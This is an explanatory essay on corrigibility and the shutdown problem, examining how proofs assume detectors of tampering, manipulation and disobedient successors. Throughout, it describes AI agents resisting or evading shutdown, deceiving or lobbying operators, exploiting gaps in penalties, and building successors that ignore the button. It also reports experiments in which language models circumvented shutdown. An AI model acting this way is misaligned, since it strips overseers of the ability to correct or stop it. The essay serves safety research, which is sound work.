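# Assumed Detectors of Tampering and Self-Modification in Corrigibility and Shutdown Proposals

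## What a tampering detector is, and where shutdown proposals need one

The shutdown problem is how to design an artificial agent that stops when its operators tell it to, leaves them free to decide whether to tell it, and otherwise does useful work. It is a simple case of corrigibility. An agent is corrigible if it does not resist its operators' attempts to correct it or shut it down. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the term to the field, along with a small model in which an agent acts, its programmers press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. Much of the later work starts from that model.

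Much of this work consists of proofs that an agent built in a certain way will accept shutdown. Many of the proofs hold only if there is a tampering detector, which can tell a real press of the button from a faked one, an honest report to the operators from a misleading one, or a harmless change to the agent's code from a dangerous one. Tampering means interfering with the button, its signal or the people who use it, so that the signal no longer reflects their free and informed decision. The proofs often assume the detector without specifying how to build it.

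### Why most goals give a reason to interfere

The agent in these models is usually an expected-utility maximiser. Its utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, and it takes the action with the highest average number, weighted by how likely it thinks each outcome is. If the numbers count cups of coffee delivered, the agent has a reason to make a press of the shutdown button less likely, provided that doing so doesn't reduce deliveries much, because a machine that is off delivers no more coffee. Soares and colleagues hold that the same is true of almost any utility function. An agent can have this incentive without any wish to survive, as long as its task goes better while it is running.

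Making shutdown attractive to an agent does not help, because the agent then has a reason to get its shutdown button pressed. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* explains this with a gambler who can win either $100 or $10. The gambler will accept a top prize of $90 instead of $100 if that raises the odds of winning it enough. Similarly, an agent that expects more utility with the button pressed than unpressed, or the reverse, will give up some utility to make the better outcome more likely. Only equal payoffs remove this incentive. Utility indifference proposals try to keep the payoffs equal by adding a correction to the utility function, so that the agent expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses the button.

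Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, reaches a similar result for a wider class of agents. His agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Under conditions that look innocuous, an agent that prefers the outcomes without a press will reliably try to prevent one, and an agent that prefers the outcomes with a press will reliably try to cause one. The means he considers include disabling the off-switch, making threats or promises, copying itself to new servers and blocking access to its power source.

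Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, disputes that this makes shutdown hard in the cases that matter most. He replies that an agent may have several goals, and that respect for what people want may outweigh the advantage of staying on. He adds that Thornley's theorem describes an agent whom nobody has yet asked to stop. In his view, a request is evidence that something is going badly wrong, and an agent that cares at all about human preferences would take it into account, much as his dog drops food it found on the pavement when told, even though it would rather eat it. This is a fair objection to the step Thorstad targets, from "most goals favour staying on" to "most agents would resist shutdown on the way to a catastrophe". But it assumes that the agent can recognise a real request, as the dog recognises its owner's voice. A request changes an agent's estimate of the danger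 only if the agent believes it is real and comes from people who have reason to make it.

The experiments Thorstad reviews support the same conclusion. Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger their shutdown. Three of the most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) got round the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind then told three leading models that they could comply by continuing to ask for the next task, and the resistance disappeared. Some of the apparent resistance may have been uncertainty about what the request required.

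### The five requirements

Soares and colleagues asked for a utility function that meets five requirements. In plain words:

1. If someone presses the button, the agent has reason to shut down.
2. The agent has no reason to prevent a press.
3. The agent has no reason to press the button itself, or to get anyone else to press it.
4. The agent has reason to create helpers or successors only if these obey the button too.
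5. In everything else, the agent pursues its task.

The task utility is the utility function for the task, and the shutdown utility is the one that rewards stopping. In 2015, Soares and colleagues knew of no way to combine the two that met all five requirements.

These requirements are hard to apply to particular cases. A cat on the keyboard may produce the same signal as an operator's hand, and the word "press" does not specify whether the agent should stop in that case. Requirements 2 and 3 are harder to apply because nearly everything an agent does affects the chance of a press, including doing its work well, which makes a press less likely. Soares and colleagues mention an agent that takes extra trouble to make a new subagent corrigible and thereby reassures its programmers. This lowers the chance of a press but is not necessarily manipulative. It is also unclear what obeying a press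 requires. If the agent is constructing a building, freezing all the heavy machinery at once may endanger people nearby, while an orderly shutdown could keep parts of the agent running for days.

### What a detector takes in, and how it errs

A detector is any function, set, predicate, list or person that a proposal relies on to sort events or actions into tampering and not tampering. Its input may be a sensor reading (such as the signal on the wire from the shutdown button), an action the agent is considering, a state of the world (including what the operators believe), or the agent's own code. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) classifies changes to the harness, the software that runs a model and records its results, by comparing the state before and after each change. The classification deliberately leaves out what the model intended and whether the change benefited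 the model.

The choice of input limits what a detector can catch. The wire from the button carries the same current whether the operator pressed it freely or because of a false report, so a detector that reads only the wire cannot detect the false report.

In the simplest case, a tampering detector outputs yes or no. It can miss tampering by classifying it as harmless, or raise a false alarm by classifying something harmless as tampering. A stricter detector usually has fewer misses but more false alarms.

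Current language models sometimes ignore genuine shutdown requests and sometimes obey planted ones. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted shutdown requests into recordings of agents at work and tested whether a model continuing from that point would stop. In one set of runs, on command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2, the models had no means of checking where a request came from. Some requests were genuine. Others were planted in a data or code file the model was reading, where anyone could have put them, and the model was wrong to stop for these. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to obey 4.0% of the genuine requests but stopped for 26 of 32 planted ones. Qwen 3.8 27B stopped for none of the planted requests but failed to obey 47.5% of the genuine ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro did fairly well on both, failing to obey 6.7% of the genuine requests and stopping for 5 of 32 planted ones,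 so the trade-off is not strict. The planted requests all used the same wording, and 32 runs per model is a small sample.

Biyani and colleagues also ran the genuine requests with a cryptographic signature that the model could ask to have checked. Qwen's rate of disobedience fell to 11.7%, and Fable 5's fell from 23.0% to zero. But some models carried on after the check had confirmed the request, several of them citing unfinished work, so a correct verdict from a detector does not ensure that an agent will act on it.

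### Three jobs

A signature shows who sent a message, but not whether the sender had been deceived or whether everything the agent has set in motion will stop when the agent does. These are three separate things to check, and all three come up on an ordinary building site.

Suppose a homeowner has hired a builder and may call off the work at any time. The builder gets an email telling him to stop. It may come from the homeowner, or from a neighbour who hates the noise and has guessed the homeowner's password. The builder has to work out who sent it, and an AI that must recognise a genuine press of its shutdown button has the same task.

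Now suppose the email account is safe, but the builder has been sending the homeowner photographs of somebody else's finished roof, and she decides to let him continue. Her decision reaches him intact, but it rests on a false belief that he gave her. This is manipulation, which is tampering that works through the operators' beliefs or wishes. It is hard to recognise because an honest builder with a good roof would also send photographs, and they would have the same effect on her decision, so a detector that looked only for influence would flag him too.

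Finally, suppose she calls off the work and the builder stops, but the crew he hired last week to dig the foundations takes orders only from him and keeps digging. For an artificial agent, the corresponding detector must recognise a self-modification (a change to the agent's own code, weights or goal) or a successor (an agent it creates to help or replace it) that will not obey the shutdown button. The detector has to judge this from a design or a plan before the order to stop arrives, because by then the modified agent or successor is already running.

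A proposal may do one of these jobs well and assume the others are done. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), for example, claims that its main construction meets requirements 1, 2, 3 and 5, but it needs an extension to handle successors.

### How a detector enters a proof unannounced

Most of these papers assume a detector implicitly, through notation or a premise that serves the same function.

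A tampering detector is easiest to overlook when it takes the form of a set of observations. In the 2015 model, the agent makes one observation from a finite set, and a subset called Press contains the observations that count as a press of the shutdown button. The cause of an observation doesn't affect whether it is in Press. If a short circuit or the agent itself can produce an observation in Press, a false press counts as a real one.

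A predicate, a condition that each thing either meets or fails, can sort actions or states in the same way. Soares and colleagues use one that is true of exactly those final actions that constitute a shutdown. Later they assume a shutdown utility function that gives a low rating to anything that removes the agent's ability to shut down fully, including the creation of disobedient subagents. Rating such subagents poorly requires a way to identify them. Soares and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that assuming a specification of the shutdown utility is unrealistic. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) apply the predicate to the state of the world. Their variable S equals zero when the AI system and any subagents have shut down, so measuring S would first require finding the subagents.

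Small differences in such a predicate can matter a great deal. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) considers giving an AI system the goal of being shut down, as a failsafe. A system whose goal is to press the shutdown button may find a way to press it and keep running, while one whose goal is to be shut down may find a disastrous way to achieve that. The paper suggests making the goal to press the button and thereby shut down, which still requires a definition of "thereby".

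Elsewhere the detector is a list of bad actions. Thornley's agent chooses among options already labelled as leaving the shutdown button alone, preventing it from being pressed, or causing it to be pressed. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) includes a theorem in which an action named REWIRE permanently replaces the agent's later rewards with a constant higher than anything it could earn honestly. The labels cause no problem in these two cases because both results are negative, and one bad action is enough to show that a kind of agent misbehaves. A proof that an agent behaves well would need a list of every bad action, including those nobody has thought of yet.

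A detector can also be a condition in a theorem, or an overseer whom the theorem assumes to be alert. Carey and Everitt use both. They call a human vigilant if she asks for shutdown whenever, on the information she has, letting the agent continue is worse in expectation than stopping it. They prove that an agent is beneficial to her if it keeps her vigilant with certainty, obeys her, and can always stop without leaving her worse off than a neutral baseline. For utility indifference, they prove a weaker version of these properties under a "bridging assumption" that an agent with no stake in whether she requests shutdown will leave her vigilant. The proof therefore assumes that such an agent will not use threats, lies or silence to undermine her vigilance.

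The paper acknowledges that vigilance depends on the human's true utility function, and that anyone who could write that function down could build an agent to maximise it and would have much less need for a shutdown button. Its algorithm takes as input, for every policy the agent might follow, the probability that the human stays vigilant. That input is a manipulation detector, and the proof requires it to be right about every policy. Even then, it covers only manipulation that affects shutdown. In the paper's example, an agent could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, and a vigilant human would have no reason to stop it.

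### Why an agent's choices make misses worse

A smoke alarm that fails one night in a thousand is reasonable to own, because its faults are unrelated to fires. A burglar alarm with one dead sensor out of twenty gives little protection if the burglar knows which window that sensor guards, because he can enter there and avoid the nineteen that work.

A maximising agent can exploit a detector's errors without any ill will. It compares many actions and takes the one that scores best. If tampering raises the score and the detector marks down only the cases it catches, the missed cases keep their full advantage. The top-scoring action may well be one of them, even if the detector is wrong about only one action in a million. An error rate measured on ordinary actions is therefore weak evidence about whether the detector will be right about the action the agent takes.

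*Goodhart's Curse* states the general point that optimising a proxy for what people value will seek out the places where the proxy errs upwards, even if it is right on average. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the 2015 paper, gave the problem this name. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes the same problem when designers patch faults one at a time. If they add a penalty that rules out the agent's favourite action, the next best may be a very similar action that does not trigger the penalty.

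The argument holds only if the agent gains from tampering and can find an action that the detector misses. If tampering brings no gain, the agent will find such an action only by accident, and the detector's ordinary error rate is again a fair guide to how often it will fail. This is one reason to prefer designs that remove the gain from tampering over designs that rely on detecting it. Soares and colleagues also prefer the former.

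An agent can also exploit false alarms when the detector's job is to recognise a genuine press. If the agent does better by continuing to run, it gains whenever it can treat a real request as a forgery. In the Terminal-Bench runs with signatures, suspicion of the request was the most common reason models gave for not stopping, at 38.6% of such responses, and few of the suspicious responses used the signature check. Biyani and colleagues do not treat stated reasons as proof of motive, and a model that was honestly mistaken would produce much the same transcript.

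## Penalties for manipulation in the 2015 shutdown-button model

The simplest way to discourage an agent from manipulating its operators is to subtract a large penalty from its utility whenever it deceives someone or blocks access to the shutdown button. Soares and colleagues considered this in 2015 and rejected it. Their model can be used to work out how good the detector that triggers this penalty would have to be.

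### The three-step model

In the model, the agent acts, observes whether the programmers have pressed the button, and acts again. For each first action, it assigns a probability to every observation that could follow. It works out the best second action for each first action and observation, then chooses the first action with the highest expected utility.

In the simplest version, the agent observes either a press or no press, and the set Press contains only the press. The agent receives its task utility if the observation is outside Press and its shutdown utility if it is inside. The shutdown utility is a fixed reward for shutting down and a lower number for doing anything else, so an agent that observes a press will shut down.

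The size of the shutdown reward matters because the agent can compare it with the task utility it would get by staying on. If the agent pursued only the shutdown utility, any reward larger than the alternative would have the same effect. Theorem 1 in the paper concerns a manipulative first action that sacrifices some task utility and makes a press less likely than a default action would. The agent prefers the manipulative action if the shutdown reward is below a certain threshold. According to Theorem 2, if the reward is too high, the agent will sacrifice task utility to make a press more likely.

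In an invented example, the default action has a task utility of 10 and leaves a 0.5 chance that the button is pressed. Deceiving the programmers has a task utility of only 9, because it takes effort, but it cuts the chance of a press to 0.1. If the shutdown reward is 7, the default action has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 7 = 8.5 and deception has 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 7 = 8.8, so the agent gains 0.3 by deceiving the programmers. The two actions are equal at a shutdown reward of 7.75, and deception has the higher expected utility at any reward below that.

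Another possible action also lowers task utility by 1 but raises the chance of a button press to 0.9, for instance by alarming the programmers. The table shows the expected utility of each action at three levels of the shutdown reward.

| First action | Task utility | Chance of a press | Reward of 7 | Reward of 10 | Reward of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 10 | 0.5 | 8.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
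| Make a press less likely | 9 | 0.1 | 8.8 | 9.1 | 9.2 |
| Make a press more likely | 9 | 0.9 | 7.2 | 9.9 | 10.8 |

The agent gains nothing from either kind of manipulation if the reward is between 7.75 and 10.25. Soares and colleagues suggest setting the reward equal to the most task utility the agent could get without a button press, which is 10 here. The safe range shrinks as the penalties for manipulation fall. With a penalty of 0.1 instead of 1 for each manipulative action, the range is 9.775 to 10.025. Thornley later extended the result to agents that do not maximise expected utility, and found that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up now to influence a later press.

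Theorem 1 assumes that one of the actions is manipulative, so it does not need a detector. Its description of that action also couldn't be used to build one, because, as Soares and colleagues point out, some honest actions fit the description and many manipulative ones do not.

### Adding a penalty

Suppose the agent loses 100 whenever a detector classifies its first action as manipulation. With a shutdown reward of 7, deception is worth 0.3 before the penalty. If the detector misses with probability m, the expected penalty is 100 × (1 − m), so the agent gains from deception only if m is above 99.7%. With these numbers, a detector that caught one deception in a hundred would remove the incentive to deceive.

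That is encouraging, but it assumes that the agent can't tell in advance whether the detector will catch it. This is reasonable if the detector is a noisy sensor, which may miss any given act by chance, but not if it is a definition. If the penalty applies to false statements and the agent misleads the programmers with a selection of true ones, the miss probability is 100%, and the agent keeps its 0.3 whether the penalty is 100 or 100 million.

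*Absolutist AI* (2023) makes the penalty absolute. An absolutist agent would prefer that nobody pressed the button, but it has a duty not to interfere with a press and another duty to comply with one. Its designers no longer need to balance the two payoffs, which is an advantage over a fixed shutdown reward. They still need to define interference, and the duty does not cover anything they leave out.

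Larger penalties also increase the utility the agent loses to each false alarm. If an honest progress report has a 2% chance of setting off the detector, a penalty of 100 lowers the expected utility of sending it by 2. The agent may then stop sending reports, which leaves the programmers with less information.

A definition of manipulation can cover almost every strategy and still be likely to miss at least one. Suppose the agent can find 100 strategies for manipulating its operators, and each has an independent 1% chance of falling outside the definition. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. With 500 strategies it is over 99%. Real strategies are not independent, since a definition that covers one false report probably covers a hundred variations on it. The calculation is therefore a guide only if the strategies differ in kind.

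The agent also does not have to guess which strategy the definition misses. The penalty is part of the utility function it uses to score its plans, so scoring a plan shows it whether the penalty applies. If the operators instead ran the detector separately and kept its workings secret, the agent would have to estimate the chance of a miss, and the 99.7% threshold would then be a fair guide to its behavior.

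### The objection to penalties in the paper

Soares and colleagues describe an agent whose utility function is not the one its programmers meant to give it. If the programmers find out, they may replace the function, which would be a loss as measured by the current one. The agent therefore has an incentive to convince them that its current function is the one they intended. A penalty for deception doesn't remove this incentive, and it gives the agent a reason to look for exotic ways of changing the programmers' beliefs that don't meet the definition of deception.

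*Corrigibility* also objects to the search itself. Even if the programmers are confident that it will find nothing, they have written a program that looks for ways to harm them, and the paper considers any such code dangerous. It compares the penalty to a refrigerating element added to a toaster that burns bread. The sensible step is to fix the heating, not to add a part that competes with the coil.

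The toaster comparison is a judgement about good engineering and does not prove that penalties fail. Many safe machines contain parts that work against each other, such as a car's engine and brakes. The argument about search is stronger because a maximising agent, unlike an engine, would look for a way around the penalties.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

Arbital illustrates the difficulty with an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it starts planning to give people heroin. The programmers add a penalty of 100 for that, so it turns to cocaine. They penalise every drug on the schedule of prohibited substances, and it starts thinking about inventing a new one. They penalise giving people any psychoactive drug by force, so it plans to have a separate machine do it, then to pay humans to do it, and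 then to run an advertising campaign that persuades people to take heroin voluntarily. After one more penalty it goes back to helping landladies, and all seems well until it is too capable for anyone to edit against its will.

Each new plan in this story is the nearest strategy that the programmers have not yet blocked. Good behaviour after a patch is therefore weak evidence that the AI will keep behaving well. The AI behaves well because it knows of no better option, and it may discover one as soon as it becomes more capable.

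Arbital expects this pattern under three conditions. The AI must be searching for whatever achieves some result, so that similar actions remain attractive when one is blocked. The space of options must be too complicated for the designers to list all the similar actions. And the designers must lack an exact criterion for what they want. Tic-tac-toe doesn't meet the second condition, because a designer who bans the centre square can check every other square and confirm that none works like the centre. No designer could check every way of influencing a person like this.

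The page concludes that an AI should work within a list of approved strategies, instead of having every conceivable strategy open to it except those on a blacklist. Viewed as a detector, a list of approved strategies produces fewer misses but more false alarms, because it forbids actions nobody thought of, which a blacklist would permit. As a result, the agent cannot use good ideas its designers didn't have.

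Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of the 2015 paper, suggested another remedy in *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*. He imagines a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase. Its designers forbid it to break white vases, and it breaks a blue one, then a red one. Instead of adding patches like these forever, the designers could have the robot treat them as examples and learn what they have in common. Ideally, a robot told not to vacuum the cat and not to use bleach on paintings would work out that it should not imprison small children. Armstrong leaves open whether this is possible, and whether a robot could do it without simply learning to manipulate the human.

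In the comments below Armstrong's post, one reader argued that neural networks tend to learn simple rules before complicated ones, and "don't break vases" is simpler than "don't break white vases". Another replied that this helps only if the designers want the simple rule. When people reward an AI by pressing a button, the simplest hypothesis that fits the data is often that reward comes from button presses, which is wrong. Detecting manipulation may be similar, since "whatever the operators object to" is a simpler rule than "whatever the operators would object to if they knew about it", and both fit every example the operators have labelled correctly. Armstrong later commented that he no longer really agreed with the post.

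Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected in a comment on the Arbital page that people are unlikely to build a system that maximises an explicit goal minus a set of ad hoc penalties, because the approach looks doomed for many reasons. He sees the nearest unblocked strategy problem as a reason not to build that kind of agent, and thinks other designs may avoid it. The page's author replied that advanced agents of other designs will probably also end up maximising something over a rich space of options. If Christiano is right, the calculations above apply to fewer systems, but they still apply to the agents in the 2015 model.

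### What an imperfect penalty can still do

The best defense of penalties is that they don't have to cover every method of manipulation. With a shutdown reward of 7, deception that cuts the chance of a button press to 0.1 benefits the agent only if it lowers task utility by less than about 1.33. A penalty would be enough if every method it missed lowered task utility by more than that.

Penalties also make the shutdown reward easier to set. Soares and colleagues note that if manipulation greatly reduces the agent's utility, a reward close to the right value may suffice. In the example with three actions, an expected penalty of 1 on each kind of manipulation widens the safe range from 7.75–10.25 to 5.25–12.75, which gives designers three times as much room for error when guessing the agent's best attainable task utility.

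Both benefits depend on the undetected methods continuing to take a lot of effort. A method that takes one agent weeks may take a more capable one an afternoon, and increasing the penalty would not help, because it does not apply to methods that go undetected. An imperfect penalty is therefore useful for an agent of known and limited ability, but it offers much less assurance about an agent that is still improving.

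Penalties may work better in training than in a utility function. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports Christiano's argument that training which rewards deference and penalises avoiding shutdown could plausibly make corrigibility a stable result. If this works, training changes what the agent wants, so it has no reason to search for gaps in the penalty. The detector is now whoever or whatever decides which behaviour to penalise during training, and when it misses manipulation, training rewards the agent for it.

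Thornley is less hopeful. His first theorem assumes that the agent cares only about the results of manipulating the button, not about whether it has done so, so the theorem doesn't apply to an agent with an aversion to manipulation. He argues that such an aversion would be hard to train by hand. Thorstad answers that it would need separate training only if the agent was already disposed to ignore requests to stop, since an agent that respects human preferences would dislike defying them. This seems right about open defiance, but less clearly so about manipulation, where the agent changes what people ask for and can then do exactly as they ask.

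### Utility indifference

Utility indifference removes the agent's gain from changing the chance that the shutdown button is pressed, so there is nothing left to penalise. Armstrong first proposed it in a technical report at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes that report as the first technical proposal for solving any part of the corrigibility problem.

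A fixed shutdown reward can make the agent indifferent at the start, but not for long. If the agent wins a lottery, it expects more from staying on than from shutting down, and has a reason to prevent a press. If it suffers a setback, it has a reason to cause one. The 2015 paper therefore replaces the fixed reward with a correction that depends on the agent's first action, a₁. When the observation is in Press, the agent receives its shutdown utility plus

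f(a₁) = E[task utility | no press; a₁] − E[shutdown utility | press; a₁].

The first term adds the task utility the agent would have expected without a button press. The second subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. Together they make the agent's expected utility the same whether or not the button is pressed, regardless of its first action.

In the example above, the shutdown utility is 7, and the correction adds 3 after the default action and 2 after the deception. The default action is then worth 10 and the deception 9, whether or not the programmers press the button. The agent therefore picks the default action regardless of how likely a press is. Theorem 4 generalizes this result to any two first actions. The agent prefers the one with more expected task utility given no press, and it will not give up any task utility merely to change how likely a press is.

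The correction does not mention manipulation, so it requires no definition of manipulation that the agent could work around. For this kind of manipulation, indifference is clearly better than a penalty.

However, Theorem 4 removes only the agent's motive to lie in order to influence the button. If lying to the programmers saves the agent an hour of paperwork and so raises its task utility, the agent will lie. It is indifferent to the lie's effect on the button, but the lie may still lead the programmers to leave a faulty agent running.

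The correction also depends on the set Press, which determines which utility function applies, and both expectations in the formula are conditional on it. Under Theorem 5, an agent that observes something outside Press then acts exactly as if it were maximising its task utility. If a programmer presses the button and the signal doesn't arrive, the agent carries on working. It also has no reason to use resources to keep the wire intact. Indifference removes the need to recognise one kind of manipulation, but the agent still relies on Press to recognise a real press, and the proof takes that set as given.

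*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) argues against relying on such assumptions. It concerns agents that learn what a human wants from the human's behaviour, but the argument applies more widely. A shutdown button is meant for cases where something has already gone wrong, so it should work even if the designers have made a critical mistake elsewhere, including in how the system categorises types of action. The paper proposes a small, verified module that watches for shutdown commands and can override everything else. Such a module could make the path from the button to the agent much more reliable, but it could not detect whether the person pressing the button had been deceived.

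### The coin and the arm

An indifferent agent evaluates each first action on the condition that no press occurs. This creates a strange incentive to have the button pressed when the task goes badly, which Soares and colleagues illustrate with a coin toss. The agent gets a task utility of 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. It can either watch or build an arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails.

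If the agent watches, its expected utility is 5. If it builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so its expected task utility given no press is 10. The coin is still as likely to land tails, but if it does, the agent now shuts down and receives a correction worth as much as winning. The agent therefore builds the arm, and would give up any amount of task utility below 5 to do so.

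This is consistent with Theorem 4, which covers only the simple kind of manipulation, changing the overall chance of a press for its own sake. The agent still won't spend resources on that, but it will spend them to control the circumstances in which a press happens, as it does with the arm.

In the paper, Press contains a press with heads and a press with tails, and neither records who pressed the button. If only human presses counted, the arm's press would fall outside the set, the losing outcome would go back into the average, and using the arm would be worth no more than watching. But an agent that can't reach the button could still commit itself to doing something destructive whenever it gets bad news, so that the programmers rush to shut it down. A human would then press the button, and the alarm would be justified. A detector that checked only for forged presses would accept this one,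 so the designers would again need to recognise manipulation.

*Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reports that several later ideas failed because they were equivalent to having the AI believe that nobody could ever press the button, which gives it a reason to terrify its user after every setback. Arbital describes a related design in which the agent treats the chance of a press as fixed at 25%. If an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting the Earth, this agent commits to pressing the button if and only if the asteroid hits, and then acts as though this had reduced the chance of an impact to 25%.

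The agent can also have the opposite incentive. If the programmers would shut it down after seeing it receive what it considers very good news, the agent has a reason to change the programmers so that they wouldn't. Soares and colleagues suggested that counterfactual reasoning might fix the problem, and several later proposals use that idea by having the agent reason as if it could not influence the button.

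### Successors that ignore the button

The failure with successors is harder to repair. For example, an agent starting a construction project might have to write the software for the heavy machinery. It can write software that safely halts the machines when someone presses the button, or software that ignores the button and is very slightly quicker to write. By Theorem 6, the agent will choose the quicker software, however little time this saves and however bad the result would be in a shutdown.

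The correction causes this. Suppose the obedient software gives a task utility of 9.99 and a shutdown utility of 7, while the disobedient software gives 10 and minus one million. The shutdown utility function penalises the disobedient software severely, as intended, but the correction for that software is 10 plus one million. If the programmers press the button, the correction cancels the loss of a million and leaves the agent with 10. It will cancel any other penalty written into the shutdown utility in the same way. Arbital traces an earlier version of the fault to the minus sign in front of the shutdown utility, and takes it as a general warning against putting a negative sign in front of a utility function.

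For the same reason, an agent that can rewrite its own code will remove the shutdown function if doing so saves a little memory. Armstrong's own version of indifference avoids this failure, according to Soares and colleagues, but it still makes agents act as if they had false beliefs and accept bad gambles.

Designers could penalise disobedient successors in the task utility, where the correction would not offset the penalty. They would then need a detector for such successors, and the agent would have a reason to build disobedient successors that the detector would miss.

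It is also unclear how much task utility the agent should give up to keep its successors obedient. The paper's requirements are that the agent keep its successors obedient and otherwise maximise its task utility, and these conflict whenever obedience reduces that utility. An agent that put preserving its shutdown behaviour above everything else could use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it was still able to shut down. As of September 2026, *The Veto Variable* still describes stable indifference to correction as an unsolved design problem.

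### The robot operator

An indifferent agent won't sacrifice any utility to keep its shutdown button working, so it is natural to give it an incentive to do so. Soares and colleagues want a corrigible agent to repair its safety measures if they break, or at least tell its programmers. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* calls for a small incentive to keep the shutdown module. Both approaches require someone to specify what the agent should protect.

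Stuart Armstrong (2017), in *Corrigibility thoughts II*, considers what happens when that specification leaves out the operator. Designers usually define a correction as a narrow physical event, such as a charge in the wire behind the button. They then put the button in a room with a person who watches the AI and presses it when necessary. Because the definition doesn't include this person, a robot that pressed the button in exactly the same circumstances would be just as good for the AI, and a second wire might be too.

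The AI may have reasons to leave the operator alone. Replacing her could be expensive, or she might know something that the AI wants to find out. Armstrong adds that even a rough motive not to harm humans might be enough to protect her. But the AI may also have reasons to interfere with her. Having a robot read her brain might be a quicker way to learn what she knows than waiting for her behaviour to reveal it. And because people die, an AI that sincerely wanted to preserve the shutdown system might think it prudent to replace her with something more durable.

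Ordering the AI to protect the circuit from tampering makes the problem worse. The operator is in the room with the circuit, so she is the person best placed to tamper with it. If the AI kills her and installs a machine that presses the button on schedule, it has made the circuit safer by the only standard it has. A detector for attempts to avoid shutdown would not flag this, because the AI is not trying to avoid shutdown.

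Armstrong sees three options: defining the operator properly, which he calls very tricky; securing the operator physically and mentally; or hoping that the AI learns early on not to harm people. A commenter suggested defining the operator as the agent that created the AI, arguing that an AI could form a robust concept of creating another agent. That definition might work for a lone inventor but is harder to apply to a company whose staff change every month. Defining the operator as whoever controls the button is simpler, but an AI that seized the button would then be its own operator.

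## Telling a real button press from a false one: Holtman's safety layer and the dispute over it

An agent using the 2015 version of utility indifference by Soares and colleagues will build disobedient software whenever that saves it a little effort. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman 2020, first written in 2019) fixes much of this problem. It describes a safety layer for utility-maximising agents of any ability and proves that the layer works under stated conditions. Like the 2015 paper, it assumes that the agent can read the state of its button correctly. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who has worked on power-seeking in AI, objected that nobody knows how to guarantee this for an agent that learns its own model of the world, and he and Holtman argued about it online.

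### The car factory

Holtman's agent runs a car factory for 25 time steps. In each step it can build ten petrol cars or ten electric ones. A petrol car earns a reward of 2 until the people press a button to stop petrol production, and −2 after that. An electric car always earns 1. If the agent leaves the people alone, they finish deliberating and press the button at the end of step 6.

The agent can also build nine petrol cars instead of ten and use the spare capacity for lobbying, which influences the people's political process so that they press the button earlier or later. Delaying the press by one step gains the agent 10, because ten petrol cars earn 20 and ten electric cars earn 10. Each lobbying action loses it the 2 that one more petrol car would have earned.

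Holtman simulated an agent that can predict the future of this small world perfectly. The agent lobbied for delay even when each lobbying action had little effect. When each action delayed the press by 1.5 steps or more, its lobbying kept people from ever pressing the button during the factory's lifetime, though it would have obeyed a press at any time. At five steps per action, the agent could prevent the press by lobbying one step in five.

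Changing the rewards can stop the lobbying, but only at one exact setting. In one set of runs, the agent did not lobby if an electric car earned a reward of 2 after the press. At 1.5 it lobbied for a later press, and at 2.5 for an earlier one. Designers would have to find this setting before switching the agent on. If the people chose the reward only when they pressed the button, the agent would have a reason to lobby them about that choice too.

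### The balancing term

In Holtman's model, a state of the world has two parts: the reward function stored in the agent's computer, and everything else, which he calls x. Sensor functions read from x whether the button is unpressed, newly pressed or pressed some time ago. The agent follows its task reward function before a press and its shutdown reward function afterwards. At the moment of the press it also receives a one-off correction:

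f(x) = V_N(x) − V_S(x).

V_N(x) is the utility that an agent with only the task reward function would collect from state x onwards, and V_S(x) is the same quantity for an agent with only the shutdown reward function.

If the people press the button after step 6, 19 steps remain. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, an agent that ignored the button would earn 19 × 20 = 380 from petrol cars, and one that obeyed it would earn 19 × 10 = 190 from electric cars. The correction adds the missing 190, so the obedient agent also ends up with 380. If it lobbies for one more step of petrol production, it gets the same total minus the 2 it spent on lobbying. Holtman's simulation discounts later rewards by 10% a step, which changes the amounts but keeps the totals for ignoring and obeying the button equal. With the correction in place, the agent built petrol cars for six steps and electric cars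 thereafter at every level of lobbying power he reports for it.

The 2015 correction uses the task utility the agent would expect if nobody pressed the button. In the car factory, the agent may be certain that somebody will press it, and an expectation conditional on an impossible event is undefined. When Holtman had the simulator treat the undefined value as zero, the agent lobbied again. His own correction avoids the problem because it starts from the state after the press and calculates the utility a different agent would get from there.

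Holtman's correction also improves on the 2015 one, under which an agent builds an arm to press its button if it loses a gamble, then takes the gamble. In Holtman's simulation, the agent with the 2015 correction did this even with a 30% chance of winning. With Holtman's correction, it declined the gamble at 30% and 40% and accepted at 60%, as an agent with no button would. But building the arm carried no penalty in this simulation, so an agent that accepted and lost still pressed its own button.

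Small side benefits can sway an indifferent agent. Holtman gave the agent actions that pressed or disabled the button and also changed that step's output of cars. The agent pressed or disabled the button when doing so raised output by 1%, but left it alone when doing so cut output by 1%.

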